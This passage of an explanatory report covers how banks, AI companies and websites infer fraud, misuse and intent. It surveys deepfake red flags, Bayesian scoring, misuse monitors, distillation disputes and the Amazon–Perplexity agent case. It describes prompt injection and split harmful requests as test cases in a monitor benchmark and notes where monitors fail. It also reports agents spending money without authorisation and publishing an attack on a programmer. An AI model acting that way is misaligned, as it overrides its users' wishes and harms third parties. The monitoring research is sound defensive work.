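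### FinCEN's red flags for deepfakes

Criminals also need accounts to receive the money, and AI can help them open those accounts under false identities. In a November 2024 alert, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) reported that banks had described more suspected deepfakes since 2023, including altered or invented photographs on identity documents. Criminals had used some of the resulting accounts to launder the proceeds of APP fraud and other schemes.

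The alert lists nine red flags. Three rely on evidence that AI made something:

- The customer's photo matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces.
- Deepfake-detection software flags the customer's photo or video.
- Detection software flags AI text in the customer's profile or answers.

The other red flags concern inconsistencies and conduct. A photo may look altered or show someone who seems too young for the stated date of birth, two identity documents may disagree, or the device's location may not match the customer's documents. A customer may refuse multifactor authentication, or keep reporting technical glitches during a live video check and ask to switch to another channel. The last red flag is a new or little-used account that makes rapid transactions, sends large sums to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges, or has many payments reversed.

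FinCEN warns that no single red flag necessarily indicates illicit activity and tells banks to consider the surrounding circumstances. The three AI flags also differ greatly in strength. An honest applicant may use a chatbot to describe a business, so AI text proves little. An identity photo is supposed to show the applicant's own face, so a match with a gallery of invented people directly contradicts what the applicant submitted it to prove. Provenance evidence is nearly sufficient in this case, provided somebody has confirmed the match. A software flag on a photo is weaker because the software can be wrong.

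Banks commonly found the deepfaked documents when they rechecked the papers used to open an account, in some cases after noticing suspicious activity such as coordinated transactions across several similar accounts. Because the alert draws partly on banks' reports of suspicion, it cannot show how many of the suspected documents were AI-made or how many good fakes went unnoticed.

FinCEN's *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* still listed the alert in September 2025 and had no newer one on deepfakes. In July 2026 FinCEN warned banks about a related fraud, the theft of US student aid, and told them how to recognise the people committing it. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarises some of the red flags, which include new accounts funded only by student-aid refunds, and accounts with no enrolment history that receive a refund belonging to an unrelated person. A bank can check for all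 of these without asking whether the applicant used AI.

### An older method of inferring intent

Courts inferred dishonest intent from circumstances long before electronic banking. In *Twyne's Case*, decided by the English court of Star Chamber in 1602, Pearce owed money to Twyne and to another creditor. While the other creditor was suing him, Pearce signed a deed giving all his goods to Twyne. The debt to Twyne was real, and nobody doubted that Pearce had made the deed. The court had to decide whether he had made it to pay Twyne or to keep his goods from the other creditor.

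The judges found "badges of fraud" in the circumstances. According to Central District Insider's *All things In Twyne's Case*, every surviving report agrees on three: the deed covered Pearce's goods in general, he kept possession of them, and he made the transfer in secret. A man who gives away everything he owns but keeps using it probably doesn't intend a real gift. Edward Coke's report adds that the deed declared the gift to be honest, which was unusual enough to make the judges suspicious.

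Each badge could have an innocent explanation. A debtor might hand over goods and borrow them back, or keep a transfer private out of embarrassment. The Texas Supreme Court observed in 1846 that the judges in *Twyne's Case* had not treated any one badge as sufficient and had based their conclusion on all of them together.

Banks reason in much the same way, but with less time and information. The Star Chamber could examine a completed transaction and hear from the people involved, whereas a bank may have only seconds to judge a payment, and the person whose intent matters is often another bank's customer, whom it doesn't know.

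### Combining the signals

A bank can combine signals with a rule from probability theory. It starts with the prior odds, the odds of fraud before it considers any signals, and multiplies them by each signal's likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

The rule is valid if the signals are independent given the outcome, meaning that one signal does not make another more or less likely among fraudulent payments or among genuine ones.

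Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 999. A customer uploads an invoice, and the bank's software correctly identifies it as AI-written. Suppose also that AI-written invoices are twice as common in fraudulent payments as in legitimate ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. The other ratios, also invented, are 5 for a new payee, 20 for remote access and 10 for a recently opened receiving account.

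| Signals counted | Multiply the prior odds by | Odds of fraud | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| AI content only | 2 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| New payee, remote access and new receiving account | 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| All four | 2,000 | 2,000 to 999 | 67% |

The AI signal is weak evidence by itself, but added to the other three it raises the probability from about 50% to 67%, which could affect what the bank does next. A complete score would also lower the odds for each signal that the bank looked for and did not find.

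The base rate of fraud matters as much as the signals. Open Banking estimates that about one in 2,500 UK payments was fraudulent in 2025. With that base rate, the same four signals would give a 44% probability of fraud. A bank should also use the rate for the specific type of payment, because a transfer to a customer's own savings account carries less risk than a payment for a car advertised on social media.

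Real signals are rarely independent, so the simple calculation counted much of the same evidence twice. If the receiving account opened last week, the customer has almost certainly never paid it before, whether or not the payment is honest. Once the bank knows the account's age, the new-payee signal adds almost nothing, and its ratio drops from 5 to about 1. The three non-AI signals then multiply the odds by 200, which gives a 17% probability of fraud instead of 50%. Adding the AI signal raises it to 29%, instead of 67%.

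To avoid this, the bank can estimate how often whole combinations of signals occur in fraudulent and genuine payments, or how much each signal adds given the others. Both methods need many examples, and some combinations are rare. A statistical model trained on past payments can learn how the signals overlap, but the bank still needs to check the model's scores against actual outcomes. For example, about 17 in 100 payments that score 17% should turn out to be fraudulent.

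### Where to set the threshold

A probability does not tell the bank what to do. If it lets a payment through, it risks the loss from fraud, *L*. If it stops the payment, it risks imposing a cost on an honest customer, *C*. Where *p* is the probability of fraud, stopping the payment is cheaper on average when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose the payment is for £5,000 and the bank could recover none of it. A phone call and a short delay might cost an honest customer the equivalent of £50 in time and annoyance. The call is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above about 1%. Refusing the payment might make an honest customer lose a £1,250 deposit, which raises the threshold for refusal to 20%.

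With the corrected figures, the AI signal alone gives a 0.2% probability of fraud, which would not justify calling the customer or refusing the payment. The other three signals together give 17%, which would justify a call but not a refusal. All four give 29%, which would justify a refusal. The AI signal changes the decision here because the other evidence had already brought the payment close to the threshold. Even so, about seven in ten customers refused at 29% would be honest, so the bank should call first if it can.

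Banks bear only part of these costs. In this example, the sending bank would pay about half of a refund, or £2,500. If a wrong refusal costs the bank only £25 in staff time, its own costs are lowest with a threshold of about 1%, compared with 20% when the customer's lost deposit is counted. At 1%, the bank would refuse many payments it should let through. Before refunds became mandatory, a bank that expected the victim to bear the loss had an incentive to let too many suspicious payments through. The 2024 rules corrected that incentive but made it more important to count the cost of wrong refusals.

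Sharing the cost also gives the receiving bank a reason to examine new accounts. It can see signals that the sending bank cannot, such as an account that receives money from six strangers and empties within the hour.

### Fraud that comes to light late

Banks need to know which past payments were fraudulent to estimate likelihood ratios, but that information arrives late. UK Finance counts a loss when a firm confirms the fraud. Victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what happened, so many of the cases in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably began before then. Until somebody reports these payments, the bank records them as genuine.

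The confirmed cases are also unrepresentative. A customer whose concert tickets never arrive discovers the fraud quickly, while someone who thinks an investment is growing has no reason to complain. A model trained on recent confirmed fraud will learn more about ticket scams than investment scams, and may give a low fraud score to the kind of payment that costs victims most. Waiting two years for better labels would help with slow scams, but the model would then be trained on methods that criminals may have abandoned.

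Some victims never report a fraud, perhaps from embarrassment. When a bank stops a payment, it may never learn whether it was right, and UK Finance does not count unsuccessful attempts as confirmed cases. If the bank treats every payment it stopped as fraud, its model's results will appear to confirm the bank's suspicions. Refund claims contain errors too, including undetected first-party fraud and civil disputes misclassified as scams. The Payment Systems Regulator gets its data from sending firms and has no information from receiving firms to check it against.

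### Frozen payments, closed accounts and surveillance

A mistaken fraud decision can do serious harm. Suppose someone sells a watch online, and the buyer tricks a third person into paying for it. The seller's bank sees stolen money arrive from a stranger and freezes the account. The seller, who did nothing wrong, has lost the watch and may be unable to pay the rent. If the bank then closes the account without giving a reason, the seller cannot tell which fact to dispute.

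The bank may have a legal reason for its silence. In the UK, telling customers that the bank has reported them for suspected money laundering can be an offence if it could prejudice an investigation. US law also prohibits banks from telling customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report. Secrecy keeps criminals from moving their money or learning which signal gave them away, but it also keeps honest customers from correcting a mistake.

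The same methods require banks to monitor all their customers. BioCatch's figures for 2025 cover more than 100 million accounts at nine UK financial institutions. Its foreword with Nasdaq Verafin says behavioural intelligence shows "not just what users do, but how", and recommends connecting data about transactions, accounts and people across institutions. Sharing a warning may protect customers at other banks, but if the warning is wrong, those banks can wrongly suspect an innocent person too. Information meant to protect customers can also be sensitive. In 2025, for example, police sent payment firms 741 notices about customers whose vulnerabilities put them at greater risk of fraud.

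UK law offers some protection. Since October 2024, banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. The bank must normally tell the customer why it is holding the payment and what information would resolve the matter, and it is liable for any interest and charges the delay causes. For account contracts made since 28 April 2026, providers must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain specifically why, with exceptions for suspected crime.

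Customers can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can order compensation. Data protection law also lets people contest significant decisions that a computer made alone and ask for a person to intervene. These remedies work best when the customer knows what the bank suspects. A person reviewing the watch seller's account could ask for the advertisement, the messages with the buyer and proof of postage, which would explain the payment far better than another automated score. If the frozen account holds someone's wages, even a successful complaint may come too late to pay that month's bills.

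The regulator's dashboard counts scam claims and refunds, but not the genuine payments that banks stopped or the innocent customers whose accounts they closed. Without those figures, the public cannot weigh the money returned to victims against the harm to honest customers.

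## How AI companies judge misuse of their own models

An AI company knows more about where a text came from than a bank, a school or a social network does, because its logs record what its model wrote and which account asked for it. It still has to work out what the user was trying to do and whether they had permission.

Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to break into its appointment system before criminals do. The tester asks an AI model why the login page still accepts an expired password-reset link, and what someone could reach with it. An intruder could ask the same questions and get the same answers. The hospital consented to the test in a signed contract that the AI company has never seen.

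OpenAI bans "cyber abuse", meaning the compromise of an information system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. The ban covers work common to attackers and defenders if it is done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". None of those conditions depends on a request's wording, so OpenAI often can't tell from the request alone whether it breaks the rule.

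### From one request to many accounts

Companies can look for misuse in a single exchange, a whole conversation, an account's history or a group of linked accounts.

A check on a single exchange can block a request before the model answers. It works best for requests that hardly any honest user needs to make. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write that Anthropic's most capable models have such checks for ransomware development and mass data theft. The question about the reset link is harder to judge because testers ask such things every day.

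A whole conversation may reveal the user's purpose. If the user says that the hospital must never find out, the company has strong evidence of bad intent. Mentioning a contract is weaker evidence of legitimate work, because an intruder can invent one.

An account's history shows what the user does over weeks. A security tester might work on one hospital's systems and then draft a report for it, while an intruder might sort through files from a dozen unrelated organisations. But the more someone uses a model, the more likely a monitor is to flag them wrongly at some point. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations at random. In a month, an honest user with 10 conversations has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and a tester with 200 has about an 87% chance. A company that banned people after one flag would lose most of its honest heavy users. Requiring several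 flags before a ban doesn't fully solve this, because a tester's work looks like an attack every time and may trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

Links between accounts can show that one operator controls many of them. Social media companies use the same kind of evidence against networks of fake accounts. Shared payment details and synchronised activity are suspicious when the account holders are supposed to be strangers, but they are normal when the account holders work for the same consultancy.

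### What 832 banned accounts can show

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers matched each account's activity to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100.

The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk, with a correlation of 0.27. The median account used 16. The highest-scoring actor, who ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30, but several low-risk actors used more. What set this actor apart was having an AI agent carry out successive stages of the attack by itself. Activity inside a victim's network was also a better guide to risk than the number of techniques. The 54 accounts that used Claude to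 move between computers within a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

Authorised testers also move between computers in a network, because their clients want to know how far an intruder could get. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic had already judged malicious, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from it. For example, 67% of the banned accounts used Claude to develop malware. That activity is strong evidence of malice if only 2% of honest testers build attack tools that look like malware, but very weak evidence if 60% do.

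The risk score adds up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so it doesn't measure intent alone. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. If each part ran from 0 to 10, the beginner might get 0 for threat profile, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for impact. Multiplying these gives 0, while adding them gives 17 out of 30.

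Adding makes sense if the company wants to find cases that need attention, since the exploit is dangerous whoever made it. But someone who intended no harm can then get a high score, so Anthropic would need other evidence before treating that person as an attacker.

### A test of 17 monitors

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how well automated monitors detect harm in the work of AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email. Their benchmark, published in October, has about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In the other, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it.

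The researchers tried 17 monitor configurations. Some scored the content of the conversation, and others scored the agent's actions. The main measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful transcripts a monitor flags against the share of harmless ones as the flagging threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

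The table shows four of the monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model. The last two columns give the share of harmful transcripts in which the monitor's first flag came at a useful time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal.

| What the monitor judged | AUC, divided requests | AUC, planted instructions | Well-timed flags, divided requests | Well-timed flags, planted instructions |
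|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the conversation so far | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | No usable threshold |
| Agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |
| Agent's latest action alone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| Suspicious passages that another model had picked out | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |

The design of the test probably explains the 0.52. Every transcript in the second group contains a planted instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent refuses to follow it. A monitor that reacts to the malicious text therefore has little basis for telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Even at its strictest threshold, the content monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. Its flags might still be useful to an owner who wants to know whether somebody tried to hijack the agent, but they don't show whether the agent obeyed.

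Monitors that judged actions had trouble with refusals. The researchers made 1,644 further transcripts by copying harmful ones up to a point and then having the model refuse. When it refused at the first harmful step, these monitors still flagged 28 to 48% of the transcripts on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A company that wants to judge the user's intent might count them as correct, since a person who asks for help stealing passwords has revealed something about their aims even if the model refuses.

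A high AUC also doesn't mean that most flags are correct, because misuse is rare. The researchers allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, and at that limit the second monitor in the table caught 94% of the harmful transcripts with divided requests. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the monitor's flags at that limit would be correct.

The monitors could perform worse in real use, because one Gemma model wrote all the agents' responses and simulated the tools. Pramod and colleagues also say that good results don't show how monitors would cope with a determined adversary.

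The benchmark also leaves out permission. In one of its examples, an agent writes a phishing email, sends it, collects passwords and sends stolen data to an attacker. A company might commission the first two steps as a staff training drill. Even a monitor that recognised the agent's actions perfectly would need information about that permission to judge them.

### Verified access for security professionals

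OpenAI and Anthropic try to fill this gap by checking security professionals in advance and then blocking fewer of their requests. OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the programme Daybreak Trusted Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme that expanded from one level of access to three in October.

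| Tier | Who can apply | Work it supports | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Identity or business registration, description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Also evidence of security testing work, background checks on staff and stricter account security |
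| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Also permission to test such systems, and an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and fixes | Identity, intended use and risk |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised assessments and vulnerability research | Separate approval for this tier |

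A volunteer who looks for flaws in a project such as curl could apply for the first tier at either OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's process for individuals includes a government ID and a "know your customer" check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An established testing firm applying for Anthropic's second tier can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw.

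These checks make it harder for an anonymous intruder to pose as a professional. They also give the company someone to hold responsible. But a verified identity leaves several possibilities open:

- The tester has permission to examine the hospital's appointment system and strays into its payroll system. The tester means no harm but has exceeded the authorisation.
- An employee of a verified firm uses its account to attack a former employer. The company knows exactly which firm it is dealing with, and the use is malicious.
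- A thief takes over the tester's account. The identity on file is genuine, but someone else is typing.

Both companies use login requirements to guard against account theft. OpenAI says that since 1 October 2026 individual members have needed a physical security key to keep their access. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant login methods in two of its three tiers and will require them in the first tier from 15 December.

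For the other two problems, Anthropic requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Authorisation is the right thing to check, but the applicant confirms it before the tests take place. If a dispute arose over the payroll system, an investigator would need the hospital's contract, which should list the systems and dates it covers. OpenAI tells members that its approval does not authorise them to test systems without the owner's permission.

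Rejection is weak evidence that an applicant is dishonest. In October, Anthropic listed reasons for refusing access, including the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that it could be forced to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest tester could fail on any of these grounds.

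### Distillation and the accusation against six Chinese companies

Distillation means training one AI model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of using it to copy the abilities of American models. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

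According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), U.S. agencies say Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also say the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence that the state directed it.

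CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies acknowledge legitimate developers use distillation, but accuse the Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale". Their case therefore depends on how the companies got the outputs and what they had agreed to, rather than on distillation itself.

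According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

### How Anthropic traced the accounts

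Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed account of the evidence. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could also reach, so the number of exchanges alone would not have identified a typical account as fraudulent.

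A typical prompt would not show misuse by itself. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning", which any business might write. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts and concentrated on abilities valuable for training a model.

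It then used other signals to work out who was responsible:

- **DeepSeek:** Accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. The metadata of the requests led Anthropic to specific researchers at the company.
- **Moonshot:** Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax:** Metadata and technical infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

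In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic's announcement does not include the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely on its description. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations of this kind and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

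If Anthropic has identified the companies correctly, they broke its regional restrictions by using Claude at all, whether or not they trained a model on the answers. Using the answers to train a competing model without permission would be a further breach. The account records are good evidence that the companies broke the regional restrictions. They also support the claim of unauthorized training, because the prompts had the usual form of training data.

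### Why learning from a model's outputs need not be a breach

In talks with US officials in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne also reports that distillation is not illegal and that developers elsewhere commonly use it.

This reply is correct about the technique but does not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. CyberScoop adds that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their own training data. Those lawsuits have no bearing on whether somebody broke the companies' terms, though they may make the companies' complaint look hypocritical.

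In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and building 10,750 training examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen model. Because the researchers disclosed this, no detector is needed to establish that Qwen learned from o1 in this project. But whether they broke OpenAI's terms depends on the exceptions in those terms, how they got access and whether their model counted as a competitor.

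A developer could obtain Claude's answers in several ways and end up with much the same model:

| How the developer got the answers | What would decide whether there was a breach |
|---|---|
| Anthropic used its own model | No outside developer is involved, so there is no breach of these terms |
| Anthropic gave another company permission | The limits of that permission |
| Users had posted their chats online | Whether the developer had accepted Anthropic's terms, and whether any other law restricted the use |
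| A contractor supplied a dataset | What the contractor had agreed to, and what the developer knew about it |
| The developer used accounts in false names from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell access | The account records, which could prove a breach even if no training followed |

A comparison of the two models that proved one had learned from the other would give the same result in every row. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, also separates authorised from adversarial distillation, and says that the technique's dual use makes it particularly hard to discourage the adversarial kind without also discouraging the authorised kind.

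People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American companies. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The answer matters for US policy on chip exports, but a company that gained little from fraudulent accounts would still have broken the terms.

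### False refusals, privacy and hidden penalties

Verified professionals still run into blocks. Anthropic warns members that its safeguards may stop work their tier allows, and OpenAI gives a similar warning. Neither company reports in its guidance how often this happens. In a September letter to a member, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting suspected mistakes and said its staff would review the specific block. OpenAI also lets members report unexpected blocks to its support staff. A review can correct the mistake, but the hospital's tester may have only a few days to do the work.

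OpenAI may offer people who fail its identity check another attempt, but its support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also admits that an error in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' access. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. It also reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

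The checks also require people to hand over sensitive information. Individuals applying to Anthropic need a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and its staff may review conversations that its software flags. A security tester's conversations can include a client's unfixed weaknesses, which would be valuable to a thief. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical problem.

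Anthropic responds that it needs the data to detect misuse by members, and that people can do everyday security work, such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws, without joining the programme. Some organisations that already have an exemption can use the programme without data retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. That would reduce the risk of a leak from Anthropic, but it does little for independent researchers because the option is only for organisations.

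The US agencies' advice on distillation is that AI companies should watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for groups of accounts that behave alike. A company that has just bought licences for 500 employees could match both descriptions. The agencies also recommend secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, because a distiller who knew about the change could work around it.

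A wrongly suspected customer would then pay for worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal. SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether this is happening to them. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. To do that, a company would first have to know which of its heavy users are researchers and which are distillers.

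## Who authorised an AI agent's action, and who intended it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions such as buying, posting or changing code. An AI company can close the account of a customer who misuses its model, but by then an agent may already have spent money or published an accusation. Stanford HAI (2026) gives the example of an agent that compares travel prices, picks the bookings and pays with the user's stored card details. The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, so proving that an agent took a particular action does not prove that anyone wanted it.

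Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about whether a shopper's permission is enough to let an agent into Amazon's store. After another agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, people disagreed about what its operator had intended. Hardly anyone doubts that an AI agent was involved in either case.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how the agent works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

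Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out until the two companies reached terms, but was now disguising Comet as Google Chrome. According to PPC Land, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

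Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number. Amazon answered that Safari passively displays pages, while the Assistant moves through the store by itself on instructions from Perplexity. During the appeal, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia, and suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers.

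Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that in March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop accessing the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. She had indicated that the decision was close. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). It cancelled the order on 4 August.

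The anti-hacking law applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that access means entering a computer system, and that it is the user who enters Amazon's, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the ruling as "commonsense". The digital rights group had filed a brief in the case and has long criticised broad readings of the law.

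The ruling concerned a temporary order, and the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access, so it does not establish a general right to shop by agent. They did not decide whether the Assistant had authorisation. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or under this one if new evidence showed it had more control over the Assistant. They wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

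On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the legal writer Yona. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is therefore back before the district court, with no order keeping Comet out of the store.

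Amazon had also just started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

### Permission from the user, the website and the law

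Chesney wrote that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The user and the website can each give or refuse permission, and the law can forbid something that both of them allow. The table applies these distinctions to Comet and three hypothetical purchases.

| What the agent does | Did the user permit it? | Did the website permit it? | Does the law permit it? |
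|---|---|---|---|
| Comet buys a phone charger that its user asked for | Yes | No | The anti-hacking claim will probably fail; the contract claim is undecided |
| An agent buys eggs when its user only asked what they cost | No | Yes, the shop accepts agents | Depends on contract and consumer law |
| An agent buys a laptop for a thief who has stolen a card | The thief did, the cardholder did not | Yes, but it does not know about the theft | No, this is fraud |
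| An agent buys prescription medicine for someone who has no prescription | Yes | Yes, the seller does not ask for one | No |

A perfect agent detector would give the same result in every row. It would help Amazon enforce a ban on agents, but the shop in the second row could not learn from it that the user never wanted the eggs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report of a similar mistake, in which Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent someone's money without authorisation.

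A user's permission does not always override a website's refusal. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same appeals court held a company liable under the anti-hacking law because it kept causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to share the messages. In the later case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the judges there had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on authorisation.

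Concealing an agent's identity can matter legally even where using one is lawful. The Comet dispute centres on the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the agent, which would have let Amazon block it. Browsers often send text resembling Chrome's so that websites work properly, so a Chrome-like string alone is weak evidence of deceit. Altering the string after Amazon started blocking the Assistant would be much stronger evidence, because it would suggest that Perplexity knew about the refusal and deliberately got around it. The two companies dispute whether this happened. The appeals court did not need to decide, but a court that hears the contract claims may have to.

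Amazon had less success showing harm. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method for a customer, and that it created security risks. The Ninth Circuit called the evidence weak, noting that only one of the security risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

### How websites recognise agents

A website that relies on user-agent strings recognises only agents that identify themselves, because anyone can send any string. It can also look for signs of automation, such as implausibly fast clicks, but software that helps disabled people use the web may produce similar signs.

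A digital signature is more reliable. Under Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request to a website with the matching private key, which the company keeps secret. The signature covers the website's address and an expiry time, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse it on another website or after it expires. The website checks the signature against the public key. If they match, the request came from someone who holds that company's private key.

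The signature does not show who is using the agent or what that person asked for. A workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* concluded that people's ability to identify "who is acting, on whose behalf, and with what intent" is still very limited. A signed request helps identify who is acting, and payment schemes are trying to supply evidence of whom the agent is acting for.

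### A signed purchase, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, records a user's instructions in signed documents called mandates. If the user is present at the end, they sign the final shopping cart. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign an intent mandate that sets out what it may buy. Here is how the first version of the protocol could handle a purchase of concert tickets:

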